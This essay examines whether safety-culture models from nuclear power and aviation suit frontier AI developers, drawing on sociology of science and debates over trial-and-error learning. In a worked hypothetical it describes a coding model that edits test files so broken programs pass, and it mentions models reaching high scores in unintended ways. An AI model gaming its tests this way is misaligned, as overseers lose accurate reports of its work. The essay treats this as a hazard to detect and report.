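# Machine Learning Research Culture and Safety Culture Models

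## Safety culture models and the work of a frontier AI developer

Safety culture is the set of shared priorities, habits and beliefs that determine how much attention an organization gives to hazards. The concept developed in nuclear power and spread to aviation, railways and other industries that repeat the same dangerous operations. Some researchers now want to apply it to frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) lists safety culture among the things that outside auditors should periodically assess at these companies. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart et al., 2026) rejects the belief that AI is too new for traditional ideas of safety to work on it.

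Frontier developers, though, are research organizations. Their staff learn what works mostly by trying it, and their field has its own epistemic culture, meaning the methods, instruments and social arrangements by which researchers produce knowledge and decide what counts as knowledge. Safety culture models written for reactor crews and pilots may or may not suit them. Judging this requires knowing what practices the models call for and what assumptions they rest on.

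### Where the concept came from

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel of experts that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on that year's accident at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine. The term spread before people had agreed on its meaning. INSAG defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), known as INSAG-4, as "that assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which establishes that safety issues at nuclear plants, "as an overriding priority", get the attention their significance warrants. A 2016 IAEA standard keeps nearly the same definition but removes the reference to nuclear plants, as the glossary entry in ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) shows. *What is safety culture?*, a guide from Britain's rail safety body, RSSB, lists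 several rival definitions, including "the way we do things around here", and acknowledges that no universal definition or model exists.

INSAG-4 divides safety duties between managers and everyone else. Managers supply a framework: a written policy that safety overrides production if need be, clear lines of responsibility, an internal unit that checks safety practice and reports to senior management, and rewards that do not depend on output alone. Individuals should keep a questioning attitude, follow procedures carefully, and communicate. Before a safety-related task, a worker should ask what can go wrong and what to do if it does, and should stop and think when a problem arises. New tasks call for more of this care than routine ones. INSAG-4 also calls for written procedures for any unusual task important to safety, and for systematic independent examination of special activities such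 as tests.

INSAG also wrote briefly about research organizations, asking researchers to state the limitations of their results, watch for misuse of their work, and pass on findings that might invalidate an earlier safety analysis. These requests are sensible, but they assume that researchers supply results to someone else who runs the reactor. At a frontier AI developer, the same people may do the research and run the system that could cause harm.

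The psychologist James Reason thought that the INSAG definition described an ideal without the means to reach it. In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, Reason (1997) proposed building the culture out of practices instead. The central requirement is that those who run a system have current knowledge of what could make it fail. Since a well-run operation has few accidents to learn from, this knowledge must come from regular checks, incidents and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not). Collecting it takes a reporting culture, in which people are willing to report their own errors. Reporting depends in turn on a just culture, in which people trust that an honest report will not bring punishment but also know which behaviour is unacceptable. One test is whether another person with the same training would probably have done the same thing in the same situation. If so, blame is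 inappropriate. In a learning culture, the organization is willing and able to draw the right conclusions from the reports and carry out major reforms. Reason also includes a flexible culture, in which control passes to the experts on the spot during an emergency and returns to the hierarchy afterwards.

Reason reports that in 1995 a passenger's risk of being in a fatal accident varied by a factor of 42 across the world's airlines, although they flew similar aircraft with similarly trained crews. He attributes most of the gap to safety culture, while granting that national and company resources play a part. He may be right, but he reaches this conclusion by elimination rather than by measuring the airlines' cultures.

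Another influential model starts from organizations that do dangerous work and seldom fail, such as aircraft carriers, nuclear plants and firefighting crews. Weick and Sutcliffe, in *Managing the Unexpected*, call them high-reliability organizations and describe five habits:

- Preoccupation with failure: people report errors freely and treat any lapse as a possible sign of weakness elsewhere.
- Reluctance to simplify: they look for evidence against their first interpretation of an odd event.
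- Sensitivity to operations: they pay attention to what is happening minute by minute.
- Commitment to resilience: they build spare skills, correct errors early and get ready for the next surprise.
- Deference to expertise: in trouble, the person who knows most takes the lead, whatever his or her rank.

Weick and Sutcliffe wrote this account for business managers and give no data, so it describes the habits of reliable organizations without showing that those habits made them reliable. It matters for research because it relies less on written procedure than the other models do, and Weick and Sutcliffe warn that a preset response can stop people from seeing an event as unique.

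### How a developer makes a frontier model

Outsiders know the outline of this work, but Brundage and colleagues complain that its details remain largely opaque to users, insurers, investors and policymakers.

In the first stage, pretraining, a company collects a very large body of text and other data and trains a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, to predict the next fragment of it. The full run is expensive and can occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, so researchers choose data mixtures, network designs and settings by experimenting on much smaller models and extrapolating from the results. Once the full run begins, the work looks more like operations. Staff follow a plan, monitor the prediction error, and return to a saved copy of the model if the error jumps. This error gives them only a rough idea of which abilities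 the finished model will have.

Reinforcement learning then turns a text predictor into a system that carries out tasks. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a person, another model or an automatic test scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Many of the problems now involve running code or using tools on a computer. Researchers work almost entirely by experiment, changing the tasks or the scoring, looking at the results and then making further changes. Sometimes a model learns to get high scores in a way that nobody wanted, and staff find out afterwards.

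Developers evaluate a model throughout its development, and more intensively before release. They run benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models), test for dangerous abilities such as breaking into computer systems, and ask people to try to make the model misbehave. This stage relies more on set procedures than earlier ones do, because several companies have published frameworks that link certain test results to certain safeguards. But it still takes research judgement to choose the tests and to decide whether a low score means that the model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to draw it out.

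Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. Engineers may have the new model write code, run experiments and help train its successors. Company procedures determine who gets access and under what security controls, but staff often decide by experiment how much to let the model do unsupervised, based on what they have already seen it do well. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover internal deployment because harm can arise even if a model never reaches an outside user.

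Release is the most procedural step. Managers review the evaluation results, decide who gets access and with what safeguards, and arrange for monitoring. The developer usually publishes a system card with the model, which describes the model, the tests and the safeguards. Each developer decides much of what goes into its card. Release still involves some experiment, since companies often widen access in stages and adjust the safeguards based on what they observe.

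The stages overlap and repeat. Researchers return to training in response to evaluation results, and internal use can begin before evaluation ends. Kroll and colleagues mention a similar sequence for AI systems in general, from data collection to monitoring, but deliberately set it aside. They argue that safety is a property of the whole system of people, incentives and technology, however the work is divided. That is a fair point for many hazards, but the division matters to anyone who has to say when a particular experiment became dangerous.

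### The five assumptions

The five conditions below are an interpretation of the models of INSAG, Reason, and Weick and Sutcliffe, none of whom lists preconditions. Each has to hold, at least roughly, for the practices just described to work.

1. Normal operation is specified, so people can recognize a deviation.
2. People can list the main hazards before work begins.
3. Small failures precede large ones and carry information about them.
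4. People can report errors without losing credit, standing or their job.
5. Work becomes hazardous at a known point, where someone has authority to stop it.

In the 1990s, according to Reason, British Airways scanned the data recorder of each flight for events outside safe norms, stored them in a database and took the more serious ones to a monthly meeting of technical managers and pilots' union representatives. The scans found these events without anyone having to notice or admit them, but they relied on assumption 1, because the airline had to state in advance what a safe flight looks like. The sociologist Diane Vaughan's concept of normalization of deviance also depends on a standard, since it describes how people come to accept departures from one because no harm has followed yet. Specifying what is normal does not catch every problem, though. Kroll and colleagues stress that accidents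 can occur even when every component meets its specification, because of the way the components interact.

The Chernobyl reactor is a good example for assumption 2 because its hazard remained after someone had found it. Operators shut down a reactor by inserting rods that absorb neutrons. At Chernobyl, most of these rods carried a length of graphite below the absorbing part. When a fully withdrawn rod began to descend, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of its channel, and the nuclear reaction there could speed up before the absorber arrived. Full insertion took 18 seconds. Staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had identified the effect in 1983, three years before the accident. The chief design engineer told the other plants and announced design changes but never made them, apparently because many people believed that the dangerous conditions would not arise. In *The Chernobyl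 Accident* (IAEA, 1992), which revised its first account, INSAG judged that under proper independent review the design defects "would surely have come to light".

INSAG's statement is very close to assumption 2. The assumption is reasonable for a reactor, since the physics was available and the flaw had already appeared once. Kroll and colleagues point to the general limit, which is that the real system may be able to behave in ways that analysts did not assume were possible.

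The aviation industry learned the value of small failures (assumption 3) from a crash near Washington. On 1 December 1974, a TWA Boeing 727 flew into a mountainside west of Dulles airport, killing all 92 people aboard, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same fate on the same approach, according to a newsletter of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs. United had recently set up an anonymous reporting programme, but an internal programme does not warn other airlines. The US accident investigation board, the NTSB, blamed the TWA crew's decision to descend too early. It also found that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had not responded to long-standing concerns about what pilots and controllers were each responsible for after an approach clearance. The crash prompted calls for voluntary,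 confidential reporting systems, and ASRS began work in 1976.

An organization can collect reports without acting on them. After an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport in January 2025, Good Morning America described earlier ASRS reports in which flight crews there recounted near misses with helicopters, sometimes within hundreds of feet. Reason also cites a Swedish study, mainly of accidents to individual workers, in which a new incident reporting scheme brought in more suggestions for improvement but no significant fall in the accident rate. In a follow-up, participants learned how to recognize a critical incident, and the severity of injuries fell by 56 percent, though accidents remained as frequent as before. Near misses seem useful mainly to people who know what counts as one, so assumption 3 relies on assumption 1.

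ASRS works by making it safe for pilots to report their own violations, and its rules show how much deliberate design assumption 4 requires. Under the FAA rule that Reason reproduces, a pilot who breaks a regulation and reports the incident to NASA within ten days escapes a fine and a suspended licence. The violation must have been inadvertent, it must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. NASA staff, who have no power to punish anyone, remove the names and destroy the original report. The system received about 400 reports a month at the start and more than 2,000 a month by the mid-1990s.

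Those figures measure willingness to report, not safety. British Airways offers somewhat better evidence. The airline promised not to discipline people who reported incidents, except in rare cases of plainly unreasonable risk-taking, and safety reports from its crews more than tripled between 1990 and 1995. Reports in the severe and high risk categories fell by two-thirds between the first half of 1993 and the first half of 1995. The airline graded the risks itself and Reason gives no comparison airline, so the drop is encouraging but not conclusive. Both schemes protect the livelihoods of people who report. Researchers, unlike pilots, also build careers on claims to discoveries, so for them assumption 4 has to cover credit as well.

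Assumption 5 relates to the Chernobyl accident, which happened during an experiment rather than routine operation. The staff were testing a turbogenerator, and the plan called for 700 megawatts of thermal power. When they could not bring the reactor back up to that level, they changed the procedure on the spot and began at 200. IAEA experts wrote in 1992 that the operating staff "did not stop and think". In their view, a test should stop when its procedure proves unworkable, while any change is evaluated through a planned process. The danger thus arises when work departs from the written plan, and the people in charge of the test can halt it at that point.

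The Chernobyl test had a written plan and people with the power to stop it, but no marked limit at the power level where the danger lay. In 1986 INSAG reported, relying on Soviet experts, that safety procedures forbade continuous operation below 700 megawatts. By 1992 it had learned that no design document, regulation or operating instruction contained such a ban, though it thought one should have. Authority by itself did not help much either. The chief engineer authorized disconnecting the emergency core cooling system for the test, and it stayed disconnected for about 11 hours at half power. INSAG believed that this did not affect the accident, but it took the long outage as a sign that safety culture was absent.

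## Sociological theory of epistemic cultures and scientific norms

Sciences differ in whether researchers may change a procedure and carry on when a test stops going to plan, as the Chernobyl operators did. Knorr Cetina (1999), in *Epistemic Cultures*, studied such differences by observing scientists in high-energy physics and molecular biology. Sociologists in an older tradition, which Robert Merton began in 1942, look for norms that all scientists share. Both lines of work bear on safety because they describe how researchers discover that something is wrong and what they feel obliged to do about it.

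### Physicists, biologists and failed experiments

Knorr Cetina's *The Care of the Self and Blind Variation* presents both cases more briefly. Her physicists worked at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, on two experiments called UA1 and UA2. They collided protons with antiprotons and searched the debris for rare particles. CERN approved the experiments in 1978 and dismantled them in 1991. Between 1987 and 1990, the physicists took data in only four periods of about four months each. They spent much of the remaining time designing, building and testing the detectors and learning how the detectors behaved.

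The physicists had good reason to spend their time this way. They never see a particle, only signals in the detector, and nearly all of those signals come from something other than the particle they are looking for. Physicists on UA2 expected about 40 top-quark events among six million candidates, which were already a small selection. They can therefore conclude little from a measurement until they know what the detector would have recorded if the particle had been there, and how often it would have missed it. Knorr Cetina counted up to nine correction factors of this kind for identifying a single particle.

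The physicists also estimate the errors that they cannot correct. One told Knorr Cetina that "the systematic error is just a way to measure our ignorance". In early 1991, theorists had about 45 competing descriptions of how quarks and gluons are distributed inside the proton. The physicists preferred to run their calculation with all of them and count the spread of the answers as part of the uncertainty. When they don't find a particle, they publish a limit, meaning the mass up to which their search makes the particle unlikely. Knorr Cetina calls this absorption in one's own equipment and its faults "the care of the self", a phrase she takes from the philosopher Michel Foucault.

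Molecular biologists handle their material every day, and it often fails to do what they want. When a reaction does not work, they seldom investigate why. They try several changes to the procedure and keep whichever version works. Knorr Cetina compares this to mutation and natural selection and calls it "blind variation", because no investigation of the problem guides the changes. Much of the skill is manual and visual. They advise one another to do experiments in person, and they would rather visit a laboratory where a method works than learn it from a written protocol.

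She does not regard this as an inferior way to do science. Molecular biology had been very successful for decades, and she thinks its practitioners would have good answers to anyone who told them to behave like physicists. They know too little about most organisms to get far by searching for causes. Their tools are made of living machinery, so they know too little about those as well. And if a virus meant to carry DNA into a cell produces the wrong protein, they can't correct the error by calculation afterwards and have to remake the virus. Each part of a field's method depends on the others, so adopting one part of the physicists' approach would mean changing the whole culture.

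The important difference for safety is that physicists keep, measure and publish their failures, while biologists mostly drop the failed version and lose whatever it could have taught them. A field that works like biology will have trouble relying on assumption 3, that small failures carry information about large ones, because nobody has a reason to collect that information even if it exists.

### Which case machine learning resembles

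Machine learning looks more like molecular biology. Researchers change the data, the network or the scoring, train again and keep what does better, often without finding out why the earlier version did worse. Sociologists of science call it "tinkering" when scientists handle unexpected problems by making use of local opportunities, and *Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning* (Fahimi, Russo and colleagues, 2024) applies the term to computer scientists. But the comparison with biology fails in at least three ways that matter for safety.

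At least with small models, a machine learning researcher with enough chips may try a hundred variations in the time a biologist needs for a few. This makes the search faster, but it also makes luck more important. Suppose that 100 variants are equally good and their scores differ only through normally distributed noise. The best score will still be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so a researcher who picks the top variant without repeating the run may mistake noise for an improvement.

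The second difference is that machine learning groups share a score. In a biology laboratory, whether a procedure works depends on how the cell responds, whereas machine learning researchers usually judge a model by a benchmark that people wrote. A model can score well for a reason the benchmark's designers did not intend, and since many groups select on the same score, they can all drift in the same direction. A hazard that does not lower the score has no influence on which version researchers keep.

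Machine learning also has little theory that predicts what should happen. Physicists can calculate what signal a particle should leave. Biologists know far less about their organisms, but they know broadly how DNA gives rise to proteins, so they can recognize when a protein is wrong. Machine learning researchers can forecast a large model's prediction error but can't precisely forecast its abilities, which is a problem for assumption 1.

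Some of the work at a frontier developer resembles physics. A full pretraining run is rare and expensive, and staff prepare for it at length. Tests for dangerous abilities also follow the same logic as the limits physicists set when they fail to detect something. If testers find no sign that a model can break into a computer system, the result is informative only if the test would probably have found the ability in a model that had it. Physicists measure that probability for their detectors, and AI testers could estimate it too, for instance by training a model to hide a known ability and counting how often the test exposes it.

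Knorr Cetina's warning about importing methods also applies to machine learning, though perhaps less strongly than to biology. Like biologists, developers rely on tools they do not fully understand, since they use models to score other models and write training problems. But a training run is software, so a developer who saves the data, settings and intermediate copies of the model can examine a failed run in far more detail than a biologist can examine a failed reaction. Fieldwork on machine learning can help show whether researchers do this, which depends on their habits and rewards.

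### Merton's norms and the discovery of a fault

*The Normative Structure of Science* (Merton, 1942) proposed that science depends on four norms. Merton wrote it during the Second World War, after the Nazi government had dismissed Jewish scientists from German universities, and he wanted to explain why science worked so well. *What Is Ethical Research?* (Christensen, Freese and Miguel, 2019) goes through the norms one at a time. Each norm has a fairly clear implication for a researcher who finds that something is wrong, although Merton did not have faults or accidents in mind.

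Under the norm that Merton called communism, and later writers call communality, findings belong to the scientific community. Merton called secrecy the "antithesis" of this norm. A researcher who finds a fault in a method that others use should therefore tell them. Under the norm of universalism, claims should be judged by impersonal criteria, regardless of who makes them. A fault that a new graduate student finds in a famous scientist's work deserves the same hearing as one that the scientist finds in the student's.

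The norm of disinterestedness requires researchers to report what they find even when it hurts them, which here means reporting the fault even though it ruins their own paper. Merton attributed the "virtual absence of fraud" in science mainly to scientists closely checking one another's work, not to their being unusually honest. Christensen and colleagues think this part of his account has aged worst. They cite the Dutch psychologist Diederik Stapel, who faked data repeatedly and found it easy because nobody was checking.

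Under the fourth norm, organized scepticism, researchers should accept no claim until they have examined the evidence. They should look for faults, even in work they admire. Others should also examine the claim that a fault exists before believing it, which is a drawback when the fault is dangerous.

### Objections to the norms

Stehr sorts critics' objections to Merton's norms of science into four groups. The most relevant here is their doubt that the norms govern how scientists actually behave in different kinds of organization.

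Over about three and a half years, Ian Mitroff interviewed 42 scientists who studied the Apollo moon rocks, and he published his findings in 1974. He found that scientists also followed a counter-norm to each of Merton's norms. *Who Believes in the Storybook Image of the Scientist?* lists these counter-norms as secrecy, particularism (judging a claim by who makes it), self-interestedness and dogmatism. Mitroff thought science needed some of them, since a scientist who gives up an idea at the first contrary result may abandon a correct one. The National Academies' *Fostering Integrity in Research* (2017) acknowledges that researchers who persist against apparent contrary evidence sometimes prove to be right.

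This is a reasonable defence of stubbornness about the origin of the moon, but it works less well for the belief that a system is safe. A lunar scientist who clings to a wrong theory mostly wastes time, and colleagues can go on arguing. If a developer's staff cling to the view that a model is harmless, the model may harm other people before the argument ends.

Michael Mulkay raised a more basic objection in 1976. He argued that Merton's norms are a vocabulary of justification, a set of phrases that scientists use to defend their own conduct, criticise others and persuade governments to leave science alone. Scientists can use the same vocabulary to justify opposite actions, such as publishing early in the name of openness or waiting because they have a duty to check. Mulkay's argument is a reason for caution when a company offers its scientific values as evidence of its safety culture. But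 the vocabulary can still constrain people, since a manager who has often praised openness will find it awkward to tell a researcher in public to keep a fault quiet.

Industry presents a further difficulty, since Merton himself thought private ownership of technology was incompatible with the scientific ethos. The physicist John Ziman developed the contrast in *Real Science* (2000), describing industrial science as proprietary, local, authoritarian, commissioned and expert. The firm owns the results, researchers work on particular technical problems under managers who set the goals, and the firm values researchers more for solving problems than for originality. On this account, a company researcher who finds a fault is obliged to tell their employer first.

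The historian Steven Shapin disagreed in *The Scientific Life* (2008), arguing that industrial research was never so unlike academic research. Many company scientists in the twentieth century published papers and had a say in what they worked on, while university scientists also answered to others and kept secrets. Christensen and colleagues partly support him, since they find that patents and start-up companies have become ordinary at universities. They also point out that companies often forbid their researchers to publish, so some difference remains. Shapin's argument is still useful because it implies that openness has to be checked at each company. A company can also be secretive towards outsiders, as AI developers now often are, while its staff freely tell each other about faults.

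### What scientists endorse and what they see

Surveys offer a rough test of these competing accounts. Anderson, Martinson and De Vries (2007), in *Normative dissonance in science*, analysed answers from 3,247 early- and mid-career scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health. They compared the norms respondents endorsed with how respondents thought they themselves behaved and how they thought other scientists typically behaved. The sample appears to come from the 2002 survey of 4,160 early-career and 3,600 mid-career researchers that *What do mentoring and training ... have to do with scientists' misbehavior?* also uses. If so, fewer than half of them gave usable answers.

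The gap was widest between what respondents endorsed and what they saw others do. A substantial majority said they accepted and followed Merton's norms, but an equally substantial majority thought scientists as a whole routinely followed the counter-norms, according to *Keynote Address* (Olson, 2020), a report of a talk by Brian Nosek, head of the Center for Open Science. Nosek blamed incentives, because careers depend on publications and journals prefer neat positive results.

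These answers cannot all be accurate if the respondents are typical scientists. They either overrate their own conduct or underrate their colleagues', and the survey does not show which. Even if it is wrong, a low opinion of colleagues may discourage error reporting, because a scientist who expects them to be secretive and self-interested has reason to fear that they will use an admitted mistake against her.

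Competition seems to make this worse. In the same survey, scientists who called their field competitive reported seeing more behaviour that violated the norms. *The Perverse Effects of Competition on Scientists' Work and Relationships* (Anderson, Ronning and colleagues, 2007) describes focus groups with 51 scientists, in which participants blamed competition for strategic game-playing and less open sharing. These are perceptions, and people may call a field competitive because they find it unpleasant. Still, the pattern should worry companies that are racing one another.

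Later surveys point to disinterestedness as the weak norm. Gilmore (2023) reports in *Adherence to norms and counter-norms* that Bruce Macfarlane and Ming Cheng surveyed British academics in 2008 and found disinterestedness the least popular of the three norms they asked about. According to *The Normative Orientations of Climate Scientists*, 42 percent of respondents linked their research to funding opportunities. *Investigating the links between questionable research practices, scientific norms and organisational culture* found small majorities committed to the other three norms and less clear support for disinterestedness. In *Why researchers cut corners*, a questionnaire with five items on each norm produced usable scales for the other three norms but not for disinterestedness.

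None of these surveys covers frontier AI developers, and choosing a topic with funding in mind is very different from hiding a fault. But a company would be relying on disinterestedness if it expected researchers to disclose mistakes against their own interests. If even academics support this norm the least, a company would be unwise to depend on it.

### Organized scepticism and error reporting

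Navaie (2026) observes in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that public benchmarks, released code and reproducibility checklists put Merton's norms partly into practice. Machine learning researchers might argue that their field already exposes error well, and Navaie agrees up to a point. These practices help outsiders challenge a claim, whereas Reason's reporting culture relies on people reporting their own errors.

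Sceptics can only challenge claims, and most small failures never become claims. The person who made the mistake is often the only one who knows about it, and if they fix it quietly, a rival reading their paper will find nothing wrong. Organized scepticism can therefore work well on published results but fail to detect nearly all near misses.

The rewards also differ. A scientist who refutes a rival is rewarded with a reputation and with her name on the refutation. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) keeps its reports anonymous because the pilots who file them have something to lose and little to gain. A research organization that copied ASRS exactly would protect its staff but give them no credit, which may not be enough for people who compete for credit.

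The physicists Knorr Cetina studied publish long lists of their own errors, which make their results more credible. This suggests that researchers can benefit from admitting weaknesses, but the errors are mostly instrument faults, which are easier to admit than careless decisions. Navaie's small pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment, or keeping the aims of capable systems compatible with human values, suggests that researchers will at least admit to general weaknesses. Nine papers had a substantive discussion of limitations or remaining risk. None of the ten cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Navaie coded the papers alone, and a new paper can rarely cite a replication of itself, so the second finding probably understates how much checking takes place.

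Scepticism and reporting also call for different standards of proof. A sceptic rejects a claim until the evidence is good, but someone who receives a hazard report should often act on poor evidence because waiting may be dangerous. Navaie's rule that people should scrutinise every safety claim as though it were false puts the burden of proof on whoever says the system is safe. An organization that demanded the same proof from people who report hazards would be applying a scientific norm, but it would become less safe.

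### A flaw in a colleague's training run

Suppose Tom, a researcher at a frontier developer, uses reinforcement learning to train a model to fix software bugs. The model's score on a coding benchmark rises from 60 to 69 percent. The company wants to use his method for its next large model, and some engineers have already begun working with Tom's model. Ines, from another team, reads a few dozen records of the model's attempts. In several, the model has edited the test file so that a broken program passes. Tom had left that file editable in both training and the benchmark.

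Under the norm of organized scepticism, the obvious task for Ines is to check the 69 percent score that Tom's team reported. She locks the test files, reruns the benchmark and gets 62 percent. Tom's team withdraws its claim, Ines gets the credit and the dispute ends. But the engineers are still using a model that has learned to tamper with tests, and nobody has checked whether other teams left their test files open, because a dispute about whether one score was correct gives no one a reason to check.

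Suppose Tom notices the problem before Ines does. Like a molecular biologist with a failed reaction, he could change the setup, train again and keep the version that works. His new score would be honest, and no sceptic could fault it. But the company would not learn that its training method can produce this behaviour, or that its engineers have the earlier version. Only Tom can tell the company, and doing so would mean admitting a mistake and probably delaying his project.

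Reason's test for blame would help Tom. If he copied his setup from a template everyone at the company uses, another researcher with the same training would probably have made the same mistake, and punishing him would be pointless. His report would let the company correct the template, look for the same fault in other runs and warn the engineers. Managers could restrict the model at once, based on a few examples, and wait for the rerun to learn how often it tampers with tests.

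Ines is in a more awkward position if she finds the flaw first. ASRS protects pilots who report their own violations, and she would be reporting Tom's. She could tell him privately and let him file the report, but he might put it off until his method is in the next model. A developer that sets up a reporting scheme has to decide in advance whether a colleague's report protects the person who made the mistake. If it does not, Ines can't report the flaw without getting Tom into trouble, and a friend of his might well keep quiet.

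## Arguments over whether trial and error can be safe

If Tom kept changing his setup and retraining until his model stopped editing the tests, he would be working as researchers usually do in deep learning, the kind of machine learning that uses large neural networks. Writers on risk had argued for decades over when people can safely learn by trial and error before newspapers covered the argument in October 2026, when a senior member of OpenAI's safety staff resigned over it.

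### How deep learning researchers try things

Suppose a team wants to choose the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network's numbers. Training wastes time if the rate is too low and collapses if it is too high. No formula gives the right value for a new network, so the team runs a parameter sweep. They train a small model with every combination of six learning rates and four batch sizes (the number of examples the model sees per step), and repeat each of the 24 combinations from three random starting points, for a total of 72 runs. They then keep the combination with the lowest error.

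In an ablation, a team removes one component from a working training recipe and trains again. If the score falls, the component was helping. Ablations come closer than sweeps to explaining why a recipe works, but they can mislead. When two components do the same job, removing either one alone changes nothing, and a careless team may discard both.

Nobody can afford 72 runs of a frontier model, so developers extrapolate from small ones by fitting a scaling law, a curve that relates a model's prediction error to its size and the amount of training data. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and arrived at

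L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Here L is the prediction error, N is the number of adjustable numbers in the network and D is the number of text fragments in the training data. The constant 1.69 is the error that would remain however large the model and the data became. The formula gives an error of 2.58 for a model with one billion adjustable numbers and 20 billion fragments, and 1.94 for one with 70 billion and 1.4 trillion. The DeepMind team then trained a model of the second size, which outperformed an earlier model that was four times as large and had used about the same amount of computing. Researchers at Epoch AI later found that the team had estimated the constants poorly, but the main recommendation still held.

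Scaling laws predict this error much better than they predict behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that the company forecast the model's final error from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth as much computing. The company also forecast the model's success rate on part of a coding benchmark. But on a task called hindsight neglect, which tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds rather than its outcome, earlier models had done worse as they grew, while GPT-4 answered nearly every question correctly.

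Simple arithmetic explains some of these surprises. A model that gets each step of a ten-step task right 80 percent of the time finishes the whole task 11 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step, it finishes 60 percent of the time, so a modest gain per step can look like a new ability. Other behaviour, such as tampering with tests, depends on how people set up the later training, and a curve fitted to prediction error does not predict it. Small runs may also miss a hazard because small models are too weak to exhibit it.

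Some researchers find this way of working embarrassing. In December 2017 Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht won an award at the field's main conference, then called NIPS, for a paper they had published ten years earlier. Rahimi said in the acceptance speech that machine learning had become alchemy. He granted that alchemists had made useful discoveries about metals, dyes and glass, but they had also believed they could make gold. He thought a field whose products affected health care and public debate should rest on firmer knowledge. One of his examples was a model that stopped working because another team had changed how some shared software rounded numbers. Another was batch normalization, a popular technique for rescaling the signals inside a network. Researchers used it because it sped up training, and they repeated its inventors' explanation of why it worked, but Rahimi saw no good evidence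 for that explanation.

In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues at MIT tested that account of batch normalization in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* and found that he was right to be suspicious. When they added noise to bring back the instability that the technique supposedly removed, the networks still trained well.

Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook, replied that the charge of alchemy was insulting and wrong. Engineers had built telescopes before anyone had a theory of optics and steam engines before thermodynamics. He also thought the demand for theory was dangerous, because it had led researchers to abandon neural networks for more than a decade even though the networks worked.

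LeCun is right that steam engines came before the theory that explained them, but early engines also exploded. Boilers on American steamboats killed enough people that Congress passed safety laws in 1838 and again in 1852, while physicists were still working out thermodynamics. The harm from each explosion happened to be limited to the people on and around one boat, so the country could recover and improve its boilers through trial and error.

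### Whether people can become safer without making errors

Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist, made the best-known case for learning by error in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He attacked a rule he called "trial without error", under which nobody may try something new until they have proved it harmless. Such proof is rarely available before the trial, so in practice the rule bans most new things. The ban also harms people who can't be identified, such as patients whom an untested drug would have cured. Wildavsky also argued that danger and safety tend to come from the same things. Vigorous exercise, for example, raises the chance of a heart attack during the workout but lowers it the rest of the time, so someone who avoids exercise to prevent a heart attack ends up less safe.

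Wildavsky accepted prevention, which he called anticipation, when people can predict a danger and know what works against it. For other dangers he preferred resilience, the capacity to cope with surprises and recover from them. A society builds resilience by letting many people try different things on a small scale, because they run into errors that no planner would have thought to look for.

The philosopher Robert Goodin, whom Wildavsky quotes as an opponent, objected that learning from error makes sense only if the errors will be small and people can recognize and correct them at once. He was writing about nuclear power, which he thought met neither condition.

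Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini studied organizations in roughly that position. *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991) draws on fieldwork in air traffic control, at a California electricity company and on US Navy aircraft carriers, and is part of the research from which Weick and Sutcliffe took their five habits. These organizations learn from small mistakes all the time. They can't rely on learning from their worst ones, because a mid-air collision or a reactor accident would do more harm than any lesson could justify and might put an end to their work. So they attempt the trials without errors that Wildavsky thought unrealistic, by analysing tasks in advance and training constantly.

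They could do this partly because they knew their tasks so well. A carrier crew lands the same few types of aircraft thousands of times and practises for months before it deploys, but a frontier developer cannot practise on a model that does not exist yet.

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that good organization was enough to keep even familiar technology safe. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he called a system complex if its parts interact in ways that operators do not expect, and tightly coupled if events follow each other too quickly for anyone to step in. He thought that a system with both properties would sooner or later have a serious accident whatever its managers did. A complex system needs people on the spot to use their judgement, whereas a tightly coupled one needs central control and drilled responses, and he did not believe that one organization could provide both. He wanted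 to abandon nuclear power.

Perrow also warned that safety devices add parts, and therefore complexity. Designers installed metal plates in the Fermi reactor near Detroit late in the project as a safety measure. In 1966 one plate came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

The aircraft carriers La Porte studied are complex and tightly coupled but have few disasters, which seems to count against Perrow. But such disasters are so rare that a few good decades cannot settle the question. Perrow's two scales, complexity and coupling, are still useful for AI. He classed research firms and universities as complex but loosely coupled, meaning that odd things happen but people have time to notice them. This described machine learning fairly well when a strange result stayed in a file until someone opened it. A model that can run code and use tools inside the company may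 act on its own strange result within seconds. The research is then both complex and tightly coupled, even if the company has not changed how it organizes the work.

### When a trial is worth its risk

A trial is worthwhile if what people learn from it outweighs the harm it may do. The possible harm needs an upper limit, or one bad trial can outweigh all the good ones. To learn from a trial, people also need prompt feedback that they can trace to a cause. A team that discovers a failure after ten further changes cannot easily tell which change was responsible, and it may have repeated the mistake several times. People must also be able to undo the trial, because otherwise the harm continues after they have learned from it.

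An invented example shows how much the upper limit matters. A developer releases an update every few weeks and learns enough from each one to prevent 10 units of later harm. Three in ten releases cause 20 units of harm each, an average of 6 units per release. On average, each release therefore prevents 4 more units of harm than it causes, so the developer should carry on.

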